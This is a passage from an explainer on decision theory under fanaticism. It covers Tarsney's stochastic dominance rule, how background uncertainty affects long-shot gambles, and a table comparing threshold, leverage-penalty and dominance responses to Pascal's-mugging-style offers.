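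The rule also settles ordinary cases that standard expected utility theory can leave open. Tarsney notes that the usual axioms allow an agent to prefer a 0.51 probability of saving 10 lives to a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000, because they don't fix how utility depends on the number of lives. If the background uncertainty has a Laplace distribution, a scale of only three lives is enough to make the option of saving 1,000 dominate.

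But if the background follows a bell curve, no amount of spread makes the gamble in the table dominate. The tails of a bell curve shrink so fast that when the background falls short of a very low total, it almost certainly does so by less than one life.

The size of the background matters even more. Tarsney wants an agent to be free to decline a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing an astronomically good future. When the alternative is saving one life for certain, the formula above allows this only if b is below about 10³⁰. But an agent that is unsure whether distant galaxies are full of life might have a b of 10⁴⁰, and dominance would then require it to take the 10⁻³⁰ chance instead of saving the life. An agent that takes vast universes seriously has the most reason to want protection from long shots, but is also likely to have the largest b.

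### Dominance over time

Unlike a threshold, the dominance rule never forbids an agent to continue with a plan that no other plan dominated at the start. If the rule did forbid a planned action, some alternative would dominate that action, and substituting it would have produced a better plan at the start.

But an agent that follows the rule may not stick to its plan either. Suppose b is a million lives, and the agent can save one life or take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10⁹. While it is uncertain about the background, it must take the gamble. If it first finds out exactly how much value there is elsewhere, neither option dominates, and it may save the one life. If it would do this whatever it found, it is in effect following a plan that the rule forbade at the start. To avoid this, the agent has to choose a whole plan and remember it.

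Tarsney has developed the view further in *Expected Value, to a Point*, which the journal *Noûs* has accepted. The view fits the incomplete preferences that Tarsney recommends in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, but these are controversial too. Tarsney also co-wrote *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears.

### The three repairs on the same offers

The next table shows what an agent should do under each repair when choosing between a long shot and saving one life for certain. The threshold is 1 in 100,000, and the Laplace background has a scale of a million lives.

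| Offer | Threshold | Leverage penalty | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives | Accept | Accept if the evidence supports the odds | Accept |
| A 1 in 10⁹ chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives | Refuse | Accept if the evidence supports the odds | Either |
| A stranger's promise to save 3^^^3 lives | Refuse | Refuse | Either |

The threshold is the only one of the three that requires the agent to refuse the second offer, and the only one that can force it to abandon its plan. An agent with the leverage penalty keeps to its plans as long as its expected utilities are finite, because it has one utility function and updates by Bayes' rule. But it still spends nearly everything on long shots when good evidence supports their odds.

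Dominance avoids both problems by permitting more choices. In the budget example, where the whole budget buys a 10⁻⁹ chance of 10¹⁵ units, an agent following this rule could put all its money into ordinary goods, all into the long shot, or some into each. It could also fund bednets one year and positronium research the next, even if its evidence hadn't changed. Anyone entrusting money to such an agent would need to know what else guides its choices.
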